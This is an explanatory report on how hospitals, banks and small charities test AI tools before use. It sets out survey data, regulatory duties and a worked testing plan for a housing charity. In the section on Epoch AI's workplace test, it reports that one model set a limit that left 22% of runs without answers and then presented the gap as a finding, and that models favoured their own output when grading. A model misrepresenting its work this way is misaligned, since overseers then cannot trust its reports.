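Hospitals that tested thoroughly were slower to adopt generative AI, which writes text such as visit notes. Of those that did all three checks, 40% already used it in their record systems and another 40% planned to within a year, compared with 61% and 18% of those that did only one. Thorough testers may be more cautious, but a decision by one or two large hospital chains could also produce this pattern.

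Published figures on testing have since fallen behind adoption. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Use of generative tools built into the record system nearly doubled, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper says use more than doubled, but it compares the 77% for all generative tools with the 32% for built-in tools. Some form of AI supported clinical decisions at 54% of hospitals. The study doesn't report on local testing, and the 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive tools, so it's not known how many hospitals test their language models.

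### Companies whose tools failed after passing tests

The evidence is much weaker for other organisations. The technology news site VentureBeat (2026) regularly polls companies about AI agents and other features built on language models. In the October 2026 poll, 42% of respondents who test before release said failures had slipped past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers (Kota, 2026, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*).

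Earlier polls in the series gave quite different answers.

| Poll in 2026 | Respondents | Had a tool that passed tests and then failed a customer |
|---|---|---|
| July | 157 | 50% |
| August | 140 | 61% of those who test |
| October | Not given | About 21% of those who test |

The fall from 61% to about 21% can't be a real change in how often tools fail, because each poll asked about the previous 12 months and the August and October polls covered ten of the same months. Either different kinds of people answered or the questions had changed. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, acknowledges that the July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44% in July.

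Even if the 42% figure is reliable, it measures the share of companies with at least one failure, not the share of faulty tools that tests miss. If one in 20 tools that pass a company's tests later fails, a company that releases ten such tools has about a 40% chance of at least one failure. The poll also doesn't show how much worse companies would do without testing. Its most useful finding is that many companies with a testing process have seen a tool pass and then fail.

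Another poll suggests that many companies lack a testing process suited to AI. Deccan Chronicle's *57% of Enterprises Deploy GenAI, but Just 15% Have Purpose-Built AI Testing* (2026) reports a survey of 101 technology and quality managers at US companies. Of the companies that already used AI in their operations, 37% had no named team or person accountable for its quality. QualiZeal, which produced the poll with a research firm, sells testing services and so had an interest in a low figure for testing. A company can also test its tools well without a "purpose-built" method.

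### What suppliers publish

An organisation that can't test a tool itself might hope to rely on the supplier's evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) looked for published studies of 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye, all approved by regulators in Europe, Australia or the US. Most of the products check for diabetic eye damage or other common eye diseases.

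| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Products with no peer-reviewed study | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Products with only one study | 8 of 36 | 22% |
| Studies independent of the maker | 50 of 131 | 38% |
| Studies that named the version tested | 35 of 131 | 27% |
| Studies that compared two or more products | 10 of 131 | 8% |
| Studies in which the tool affected patients' care | 11 of 131 | 8% |

A hospital choosing between two products would rarely find a study that had tested both on the same patients. It would also struggle to tell whether a study applied to the version on sale, because nearly three quarters of the studies did not clearly report which version they tested. It could not easily check whether the patients resembled its own either, because the studies reported age or sex for only about half of their 192 patient groups, and ethnicity for 21%.

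Evidence from actual use was the scarcest. The 11 studies in which the tool affected care covered only seven products, and only one of these studies was a randomised trial. The other 29 products had no published study of what happened when a clinic acted on their output. Ong and colleagues often could not tell whether a study had been a silent run, because the descriptions were too vague.

A product without published studies may still work well. The maker may have given the regulator good unpublished evidence. National screening services in Scotland and Portugal had each used one of the 36 products for more than a decade. But hospitals usually can't see the evidence the regulator saw. Only the US regulator, the FDA, publishes summaries of the main trials behind its approvals, and it had approved three of the 36 products.

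The charity can at least ask a supplier which version it tested, on whose cases, and whether anyone outside the company ran the test. If the supplier can't say which version it tested, its accuracy figures may come from a different version than the one it supplies.

### Which tests the rules ask for

Four sets of rules and guidance divide the work differently between the maker of a tool and the organisation that uses it.

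| Rules | What the maker must provide | What the user must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance for banks | No direct duty | Validate the model, compare it with outcomes and monitor it | Not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Tests before sale, against thresholds set in advance | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US hospital guidance | Answers to hospitals' questions about testing | Assess risks and monitor | Voluntary |
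| Medical-device rules | Evidence before sale and follow-up afterwards | Generally no test of its own | Binding |

None of these obliges the user to carry out a silent run or a pilot with a comparison group.

### Banks and the $30 billion line

The guidance for US banks comes closest to requiring a backtest where the tool is used. In April 2026 three bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), replaced the version they had used since 2011. Under the new text, described in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), sound validation includes checking that a model's design makes sense and comparing its estimates with what happened. The guidance also covers models from outside suppliers, so the regulators expect banks to do more than accept a supplier's figures.

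However, a bank that ignores the guidance faces no penalty. According to the bulletin, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under the Basel scheme, by contrast, ten exceptions in a year automatically raise a bank's capital requirement.

Small banks have even less to do. The guidance formally applies to community banks (small local lenders), but the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank should pay attention if it uses many models or unusually complex ones, or does business beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already said in 2025 that it does not require community banks to validate their models every year.

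The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the same applications. Other laws, including those against discrimination in lending, still apply to both. The guidance sets no validation expectations for the excluded tools, although banks have had the least time to understand them. The regulators plan to ask banks and others for information about AI, so they may fill this gap later.

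### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the maker of an AI tool to do most of the testing. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people for credit and sorting emergency patients. The maker must test such a tool before selling it, using measures and thresholds defined in advance. These thresholds work like a gate, although the maker mostly chooses them.

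The Act also allows, but doesn't require, makers to test high-risk tools in real-world conditions before selling them. The authorities must approve the test plan and, with some exceptions, the people involved must give informed consent. A test may last up to six months and be extended once for up to another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's output. These conditions would suit a controlled pilot, but they don't include a comparison group.

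The Act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk tool a deployer. A deployer must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. If it controls the data that go into the tool, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose. Public bodies and some companies must also assess the effects on people's rights before first use. A deployer can meet all these duties without measuring the tool's recall on its own cases.

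These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Small deployers get no general exemption, although small companies face lower maximum fines and small makers can file simpler documents. An EU charity that used AI to assess housing requests on behalf of a public authority might fall under the high-risk rules, but one that used it only to sort its own inbox probably would not.

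### Hospitals and medical devices

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of hospitals and technology companies. They advise hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether the test patients were similar to the hospital's own, and then to monitor the tool according to its risk. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission introduced a certification for the responsible use of AI, the first designed for US healthcare organisations. Certification is voluntary, so hospitals that already test their tools are probably the most likely to seek it.

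Medical-device rules are binding, but mainly on the maker, which must satisfy a regulator or an approved inspection body before selling the product and follow up problems afterwards. In the EU, makers of products in the lowest risk class can normally declare for themselves that a product meets the rules. Ten of the 35 eye products approved there were in this class. Ong and colleagues point out that because the rules have to fit every kind of device, they leave room for different views on how much evidence an AI product needs. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice themselves.

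*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, found that most of them treat validation or evaluation as essential. A hospital that wants to do more than the rules require will find this general advice more easily than practical instructions. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026) examined 46 sets of guidance and found that 88% were meant for research purposes, such as reporting a study. Only 11.4% called for thorough validation matched to the tool's intended use.

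### Should the law require local tests?

The argument for requiring local tests is that some faults exist only where the tool is used. For example, the image-format fault in the infant kidney model was discovered only when the model ran on live scans. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that most failures of predictive accuracy in healthcare are caused by differences between the patients in a test and those in real use. It uses Epic's first sepsis model as its example, which is imperfect because the main problem there was Epic's definition of sepsis, and a regulator could have found that fault once for every hospital. But the model's accuracy also varied between hospitals, and no central test could have shown how well it would do at a particular one.

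Voluntary testing also means that hospitals with the least money test the least, so their patients face the same tools with fewer checks. Requiring tests, especially with funding, could change that.

The main objection is that many small organisations can't produce a meaningful result. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* finds that rural providers often have too little data, or data too poor, for a robust evaluation. Suppose a law made each of 100 small hospitals test a tool on 20 patients with the disease and reject it if it missed five or more. If the tool's true recall were 90%, about four hospitals would reject it by chance. If it were only 70%, about 24 hospitals would accept it, each with an official passing result.

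A requirement could also turn into paperwork, since there are still no formal guidelines for silent runs. Some small hospitals couldn't afford the test and would give up tools that would help their patients. There is no good evidence on how many failures a requirement would prevent.

Local tests find some faults better than others. A few dozen cases sent through the live connection can reveal that a tool receives the wrong image format or cuts off long messages, and a month of output hidden from staff shows how many flags they would have to read. Even a small organisation can run these tests. But a few dozen cases can't establish the rate of rare dangerous errors, so it makes more sense to require that evidence from the maker, who would publish results from several independent sites and the exact version tested.

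If lawmakers exempt some organisations from local tests, size alone is a poor way to choose them. The $30 billion threshold makes some sense for banks, because a large bank's failure can harm the whole economy. But a family that loses its home because a tool missed its request is harmed just as much when the charity is small. An exemption based on possible harm would let a small charity skip testing a tool that drafts its newsletter, but would still require it to test a tool that decides which families wait.

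## Validation in organisations with few cases and few staff

The housing charity gets only 60 urgent requests a year on which to test a tool, and the ten caseworkers who answer them would also run the test. Small organisations also tend to lack technical skill and bargaining power with suppliers.

Keen staff don't make up for these shortages. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) reports that staff regularly used tools such as ChatGPT in their own work, but their organisations had not moved beyond pilots. The pilots were instructive but often stalled because the organisations lacked suitable data structures, technical expertise or clear lines of accountability. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (2025), a literature review, finds that smaller organisations tend to use off-the-shelf or open-source tools, while large ones are better able to build their own.

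An organisation that buys a ready-made tool depends on the supplier for information about it. A thorough evaluation needs data, logs and access to the model, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that organisations using other companies' tools rarely get what they need. Small charities also have little research to learn from. According to *AMINA* (2026), studies of AI at work have concentrated on well-resourced professional teams and largely left out volunteer-run groups.

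### A plan for the charity

The charity can still run a useful test in 11 months with about 250 hours of staff time. That is between six and seven weeks of full-time work for one person, and costs about £6,200 at £25 an hour.

| Stage | Length | Staff hours | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 2 months | 100 | At most 18 of 240 urgent requests missed; a known cause and a remedy for any irreversible error |
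| Silent run | 3 months | 46 | At most two of about 15 urgent requests missed; no request lost on the way to the tool; at most six flags a week on average |
| Pilot | 6 months | 102 | At most one urgent request left overnight in the weeks with the tool; no irreversible error |

For the backtest, the charity gathers the 300 urgent requests from the past five years and 300 ordinary ones chosen at random, provided that the rules on urgency haven't changed. It uses the oldest fifth of each group to write the prompt and set the cut-off, then scores the tool once on the remaining 240 of each. Restoring each file to what it contained on the day it arrived takes about four minutes, or 40 hours for all 600. Two caseworkers then spend 25 hours separately re-reading 150 of the ordinary requests, in case staff overlooked an urgent one. Defining dangerous errors and writing the gates takes another ten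 hours. Writing the prompt, running the tool and examining every miss takes 25.

Caseworkers working alone leave about 10% of urgent requests in the ordinary queue overnight, so the gate has to stop a tool that does no better. With a limit of 18 misses, a tool that misses 10% of urgent requests would pass 12% of the time, and a tool that misses 5% would fail 3% of the time. The limit can distinguish the two this well only because the charity used five years of past cases. If the tool fails, the charity has lost 100 hours instead of 248.

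In the silent run, connecting the tool and testing the connection on old requests takes about 20 hours. A senior caseworker spends another eight hours on the evening check of requests that only the tool flagged. A panel of two needs 18 hours to judge the flagged requests and a sample of the others.

In the pilot, the charity tosses a coin to decide which week in each pair uses the tool. In those weeks caseworkers read the flagged requests first, and before going home one of them spends about a minute on each request marked "not urgent". There are about 260 of these in 13 weeks, so this takes about four hours. Training and the afternoon test with deliberately wrong outputs take 40 hours, the panel takes 32, and the caseworker who runs the project spends an hour a week on it, or 26 hours in total. That caseworker needs the authority to stop the pilot, because one reason pilots stall is that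 no one is accountable for them.

The pilot pauses if a second urgent request stays in the queue overnight during a week with the tool. Such weeks will include about 15 urgent requests. If the tool and the evening reader together miss 1% of them, the pilot has a 1% chance of pausing unnecessarily. The chance of a pause rises to 45% if they miss 10%, and to 96% if they miss 30%.

By the end, the charity has scored the tool on about 285 urgent requests, because the tool keeps running with its output hidden in the weeks when staff don't use it. Suppose it missed 14 of them. The miss rate is then 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 8%. Even if none of the 14 errors was irreversible, irreversible errors could still happen as often as about once every 19 months. This follows from the zero-error bound. If no such error occurs in T years' worth of cases, the rate could still be as high as 3/T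 a year, and 285 urgent requests are 4.75 years' worth.

Even if the two caseworkers found nothing urgent among the 150 ordinary requests they re-read, staff could still be overlooking as many as 23 urgent requests a year. The pilot also can't show whether the tool halves the share of urgent requests that staff miss, because showing that would take over 14 years of cases. And if waiting times fall in the weeks with the tool, the evening reading may be part of the reason.

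### Limiting what the tool can do

If the charity can't gather enough evidence that a use is safe, it can restrict the tool to a use that needs less evidence. It might let the tool move requests up the queue but not close them, refuse help or write to a landlord. A wrong position in the queue can be corrected as long as someone reads the request before the family's deadline, so under the plan someone reads the remaining requests every evening.

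An organisation that can't review every output should review the kind whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed. For the charity this is "not urgent", because a caseworker who opens a request wrongly marked urgent sees the mistake at once. For a research funder it is "reject". *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation has two evaluators check this output, tells applicants about the AI screening and lets them opt out.

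If staff read every "not urgent" request, the tool saves the charity almost no reading. At a minute each, those requests would take 17 hours a year, while skimming all 1,200 requests without the tool would take 20. The tool is useful as a second check. A caseworker who recognises 80% of the urgent requests when skimming would miss 12 a year, and the tool alone would miss three. Together they would miss 0.6 a year, or about one every 20 months, if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, since both can miss an emergency mentioned only in the last line of a message. If the caseworker recognises only half of the urgent requests that the tool missed, the charity will miss one or two a year.

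### Random spot checks

A cheaper limit is to read only a random share of the "not urgent" requests. The chance that this reveals at least one missed request is

1 − (1 − s × r)^m

where s is the share of requests that someone reads, r is the share of urgent requests that the reader recognises, and m is the number of urgent requests the tool missed. The table assumes a careful reader who takes five minutes per request and recognises every urgent one.

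| Share read | Hours a year | Chance of finding any, if the tool missed 3 | Chance of finding any, if the tool missed 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 27% | 72% |
| 20% | 17 | 49% | 93% |
| 50% | 43 | 88% | over 99% |

With the 20% check, the charity would have a 93% chance of noticing within a year if the tool's recall had dropped from 95% to 80%. That chance would fall to 88% if the reader recognised only 80% of the urgent requests. The charity should write this detection rate into its plan, because "we do regular spot checks" could equally describe the check in the first row of the table.

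A spot check protects only the families whose requests are in the sample. In the same 17 hours, the charity can read a fifth of the "not urgent" requests carefully or all of them quickly. If the tool misses three urgent requests, the careful check will find 0.6 of them on average. The quick one will find 2.4, assuming again that a quick reader recognises 80% of them. A charity this small should therefore read everything. A service with a hundred times as many requests would need 1,700 hours a year to do the same, roughly one full-time job, and might reasonably choose spot checks for errors that it can correct later.

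### Pooling cases, software and assessors

The quickest way to get more cases is to run the pilot jointly with other organisations. A pilot needs more than 860 urgent requests to detect a halving in the number missed. Fifteen charities of the same size would together receive 900 in a year. Each would alternate weeks with and without the tool, so that differences between charities largely cancel out. They would all have to use the same frozen version of the tool. They would also have to agree on what "urgent" means, which may take longer than the pilot.

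Larger organisations already pool their tests. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester shared one silent run of a chest X-ray tool, and six organisations in Los Angeles County took part in a single chatbot pilot. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe a project in which 13 research funders from three continents spent two years comparing their uses of AI. The institute that ran the project also offers a platform where funders can put their records into a common anonymous format, under a shared legal framework, to analyse specific questions. Funders find it hard to share these records because applicants supplied the information in confidence. Turning the platform into a permanent repository would also need considerable, continuing funding.

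Charities that build a shared test set would face the same privacy problem. They should also keep the set away from suppliers, because once a supplier has tuned its tool on those cases, a good score on them is weak evidence that the tool will work on new ones. One charity or a university could hold the cases, run each tool on them and report only the counts.

Software is easier to share. The Swiss National Science Foundation publishes the code it uses to match reviewers to proposals and, separately, some trained models. Hospitals in New York and Munich use shared software for their silent runs. But sharing would save the housing charity only 55 of its 248 hours at most, even if another charity had already written the harm grades, the prompt and the connection. It would still have to restore its own files, test its own connection and train its staff.

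Outside assessors can supply some of the missing skill. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers free materials for an outside review. The materials include a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people affected, a rubric of good practice and a report template. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method picks up problems specific to a tool.

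The evidence is limited because the researchers applied the method themselves in both cases and did not try to show that a better process leads to better results. An assessor could notice that the charity has no rule for stopping its pilot, but couldn't provide the urgent cases the charity lacks. The "la Caixa" Foundation hired one company as its technical partner and another to review the process, which at least kept the builder from reviewing its own work. Newman-Griffis and colleagues advise funders to ask what happens when a consultant leaves. For the charity, this means at least one caseworker should know how to rerun the backtest.

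### Borrowing results from elsewhere

If the charity can't join a shared test, it may still be able to use other organisations' results. Suppose other housing charities tested the same tool on 300 urgent requests and it missed three. In the charity's own test, the tool missed none of 60 urgent requests. The charity decides that the others are similar enough to count each of their cases as half a case.

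A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes how plausible each possible miss rate is. Its average is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and is a common starting point. Each miss then adds one to a, and each urgent request that the tool found adds one to b. At half weight, the three misses and 297 successes elsewhere add 1.5 and 148.5. The charity's own 60 successes count in full:

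Beta(1 + 1.5 + 0, 1 + 148.5 + 60) = Beta(2.5, 209.5)

| Weight of the outside cases | Distribution | Average miss rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 61) | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Half | Beta(2.5, 209.5) | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Full | Beta(4, 358) | 1.1% | 2.1% |

The borrowed cases barely change the average but cut the upper limit almost in half, so the charity has to allow for one or two missed urgent requests a year instead of nearly three. No formula gives the right weight for these cases, so the charity should choose a weight before seeing its own results and report the upper limit for several weights.

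Borrowing outside results is unsafe when the charity's own results contradict them. If the tool had missed six of the charity's 60 urgent requests, the same calculation would give an average of 4.0%, well below the 10% the charity had observed. With a true miss rate of 1%, six or more misses in 60 would happen only about once in 30,000 tests. The tool clearly works differently at this charity, so the charity should drop the outside cases and look for the reason.

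Borrowing another organisation's results is also unsafe when the cases differ in a way that matters to the tool. The Swiss funder compared the five reviewers its software ranked highest for a proposal with those that staff had chosen. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the software's best method agreed with staff 92% of the time in the life sciences but only 68% in the social sciences and humanities, where scholars publish more books and write more often in languages other than English. A funder of history research that relied on the life science figure would be badly misled. Similarly, the housing charity should not borrow results from charities whose clients nearly all write in their first language.

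Results that a supplier has selected deserve little or no weight, because the supplier may have left out customers for whom the tool did badly. Results for another version of the tool don't count either. Outside evidence can't replace a test of the charity's own connection, which may have faults that other charities' connections don't.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A small organisation can also learn a lot from a test on a handful of its own tasks. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, to find out whether AI models could do its staff's jobs. One researcher chose three real tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get AI agents to complete it on their own, but the agents failed all three.

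The group then built a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

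Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count 65% as a failure because the models did better on the easier requirements and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results from an employee. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. The test also showed that Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

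*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. An organisation using only public benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer either.

With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task, the 95% interval for the average difference across 11 tasks would run from about 0 to 34 points. The charity would get a more precise estimate by comparing two models on 240 urgent requests, although it would learn nothing about their other skills. Epoch's result is also about research and design, so it doesn't show which model is better at sorting housing requests.

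Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which matters to small organisations that may be tempted to let a model do the grading. RAND, a US research institute, describes expert grading as slow and expensive, but warns that AI graders can be biased and can give different grades from experts, particularly in specialised or safety-critical fields. If the charity's tool summarises requests, the same model should not be the only check on whether the summaries are complete.

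An AI grader can still save time if people check it. Two caseworkers could first grade 50 summaries and see how many serious omissions the grader misses. If it does well, they could read every summary it rejects and a random sample of those it approves. The formula for spot checks gives the chance of finding an error among the approved summaries.

### Questions for a supplier

Before signing a contract, the charity should ask the supplier:

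- Which exact version did you test, and is it the version we would get?
- How many urgent cases were in the test, and how many did the tool miss?
- Whose cases were they, who decided the right answers, and did anyone outside your company run the test?
- How many versions or prompts did you try on those cases before choosing this one?
- Can we run the tool with its output hidden and download the result for every request?
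- Can we set the cut-off ourselves?
- Will you keep the version fixed during our pilot and tell us before you change it?
- Where do you store our requests, for how long, and do you train on them?
- Which customers have stopped using the tool, and can we speak to one?
- Can we share our results with other charities?

A supplier may ignore a charity with only 1,200 requests a year. The charity can still do much of the validation alone, because a backtest needs only the tool's output. If the privacy terms are acceptable, it can run old requests through an ordinary account. But it can't pool its results with other charities if the contract forbids sharing them. Fifteen charities that negotiate together have a better chance of getting such a clause removed.

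### When testing delays a useful tool

The plan delays help for some families. Suppose the tool would halve the number of urgent requests left overnight, from six to three a year. Switching it on at once would spare about three families a night's wait over the 11 months. Under the plan, the pilot spares about one family, and the evening checks in the silent run perhaps spare another. Testing therefore leaves one or two families waiting overnight and takes 250 hours that caseworkers could have spent on other clients.

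The delay can also widen existing gaps between organisations. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* predicts that better-resourced organisations will benefit from AI while those that serve more vulnerable communities fall further behind. Heavy testing requirements would add to this inequality.

But skipping the tests risks putting a bad tool into use. If the tool misses 20% of urgent requests and caseworkers come to rely on it, they will leave 12 urgent requests a year overnight instead of six, which is five or six extra over the 11 months. A good tool would have spared two families, so skipping the tests makes sense only if the chance of a bad tool is below about a quarter. The threshold should be even lower, because without tests nobody might notice the bad tool after the 11 months either.

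The charity can avoid most of this dilemma by narrowing the first use. Once the tool has passed the backtest and a check of the connection, caseworkers could let it move requests up the queue while still reading every request the same day. A bad tool would then mostly waste their time, and families would get its help after between two and three months instead of 11. The charity would lose the silent run's record of decisions made without the tool's influence, but it could keep some of that record by hiding the output in randomly chosen weeks. The case for starting early is even stronger for an organisation that now leaves messages unread for a week.

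Narrowing doesn't help if the tool is meant to remove the person. Suppose a supplier offers a tool that closes requests without anyone reading them, and the charity wants to be confident that the tool causes irreversible harm less than once in ten years. By the zero-error bound, the charity would need 30 years of cases without such an error. It should decline that use, at least until it finds partners, since fifteen charities could collect 30 years' worth of cases in two years.
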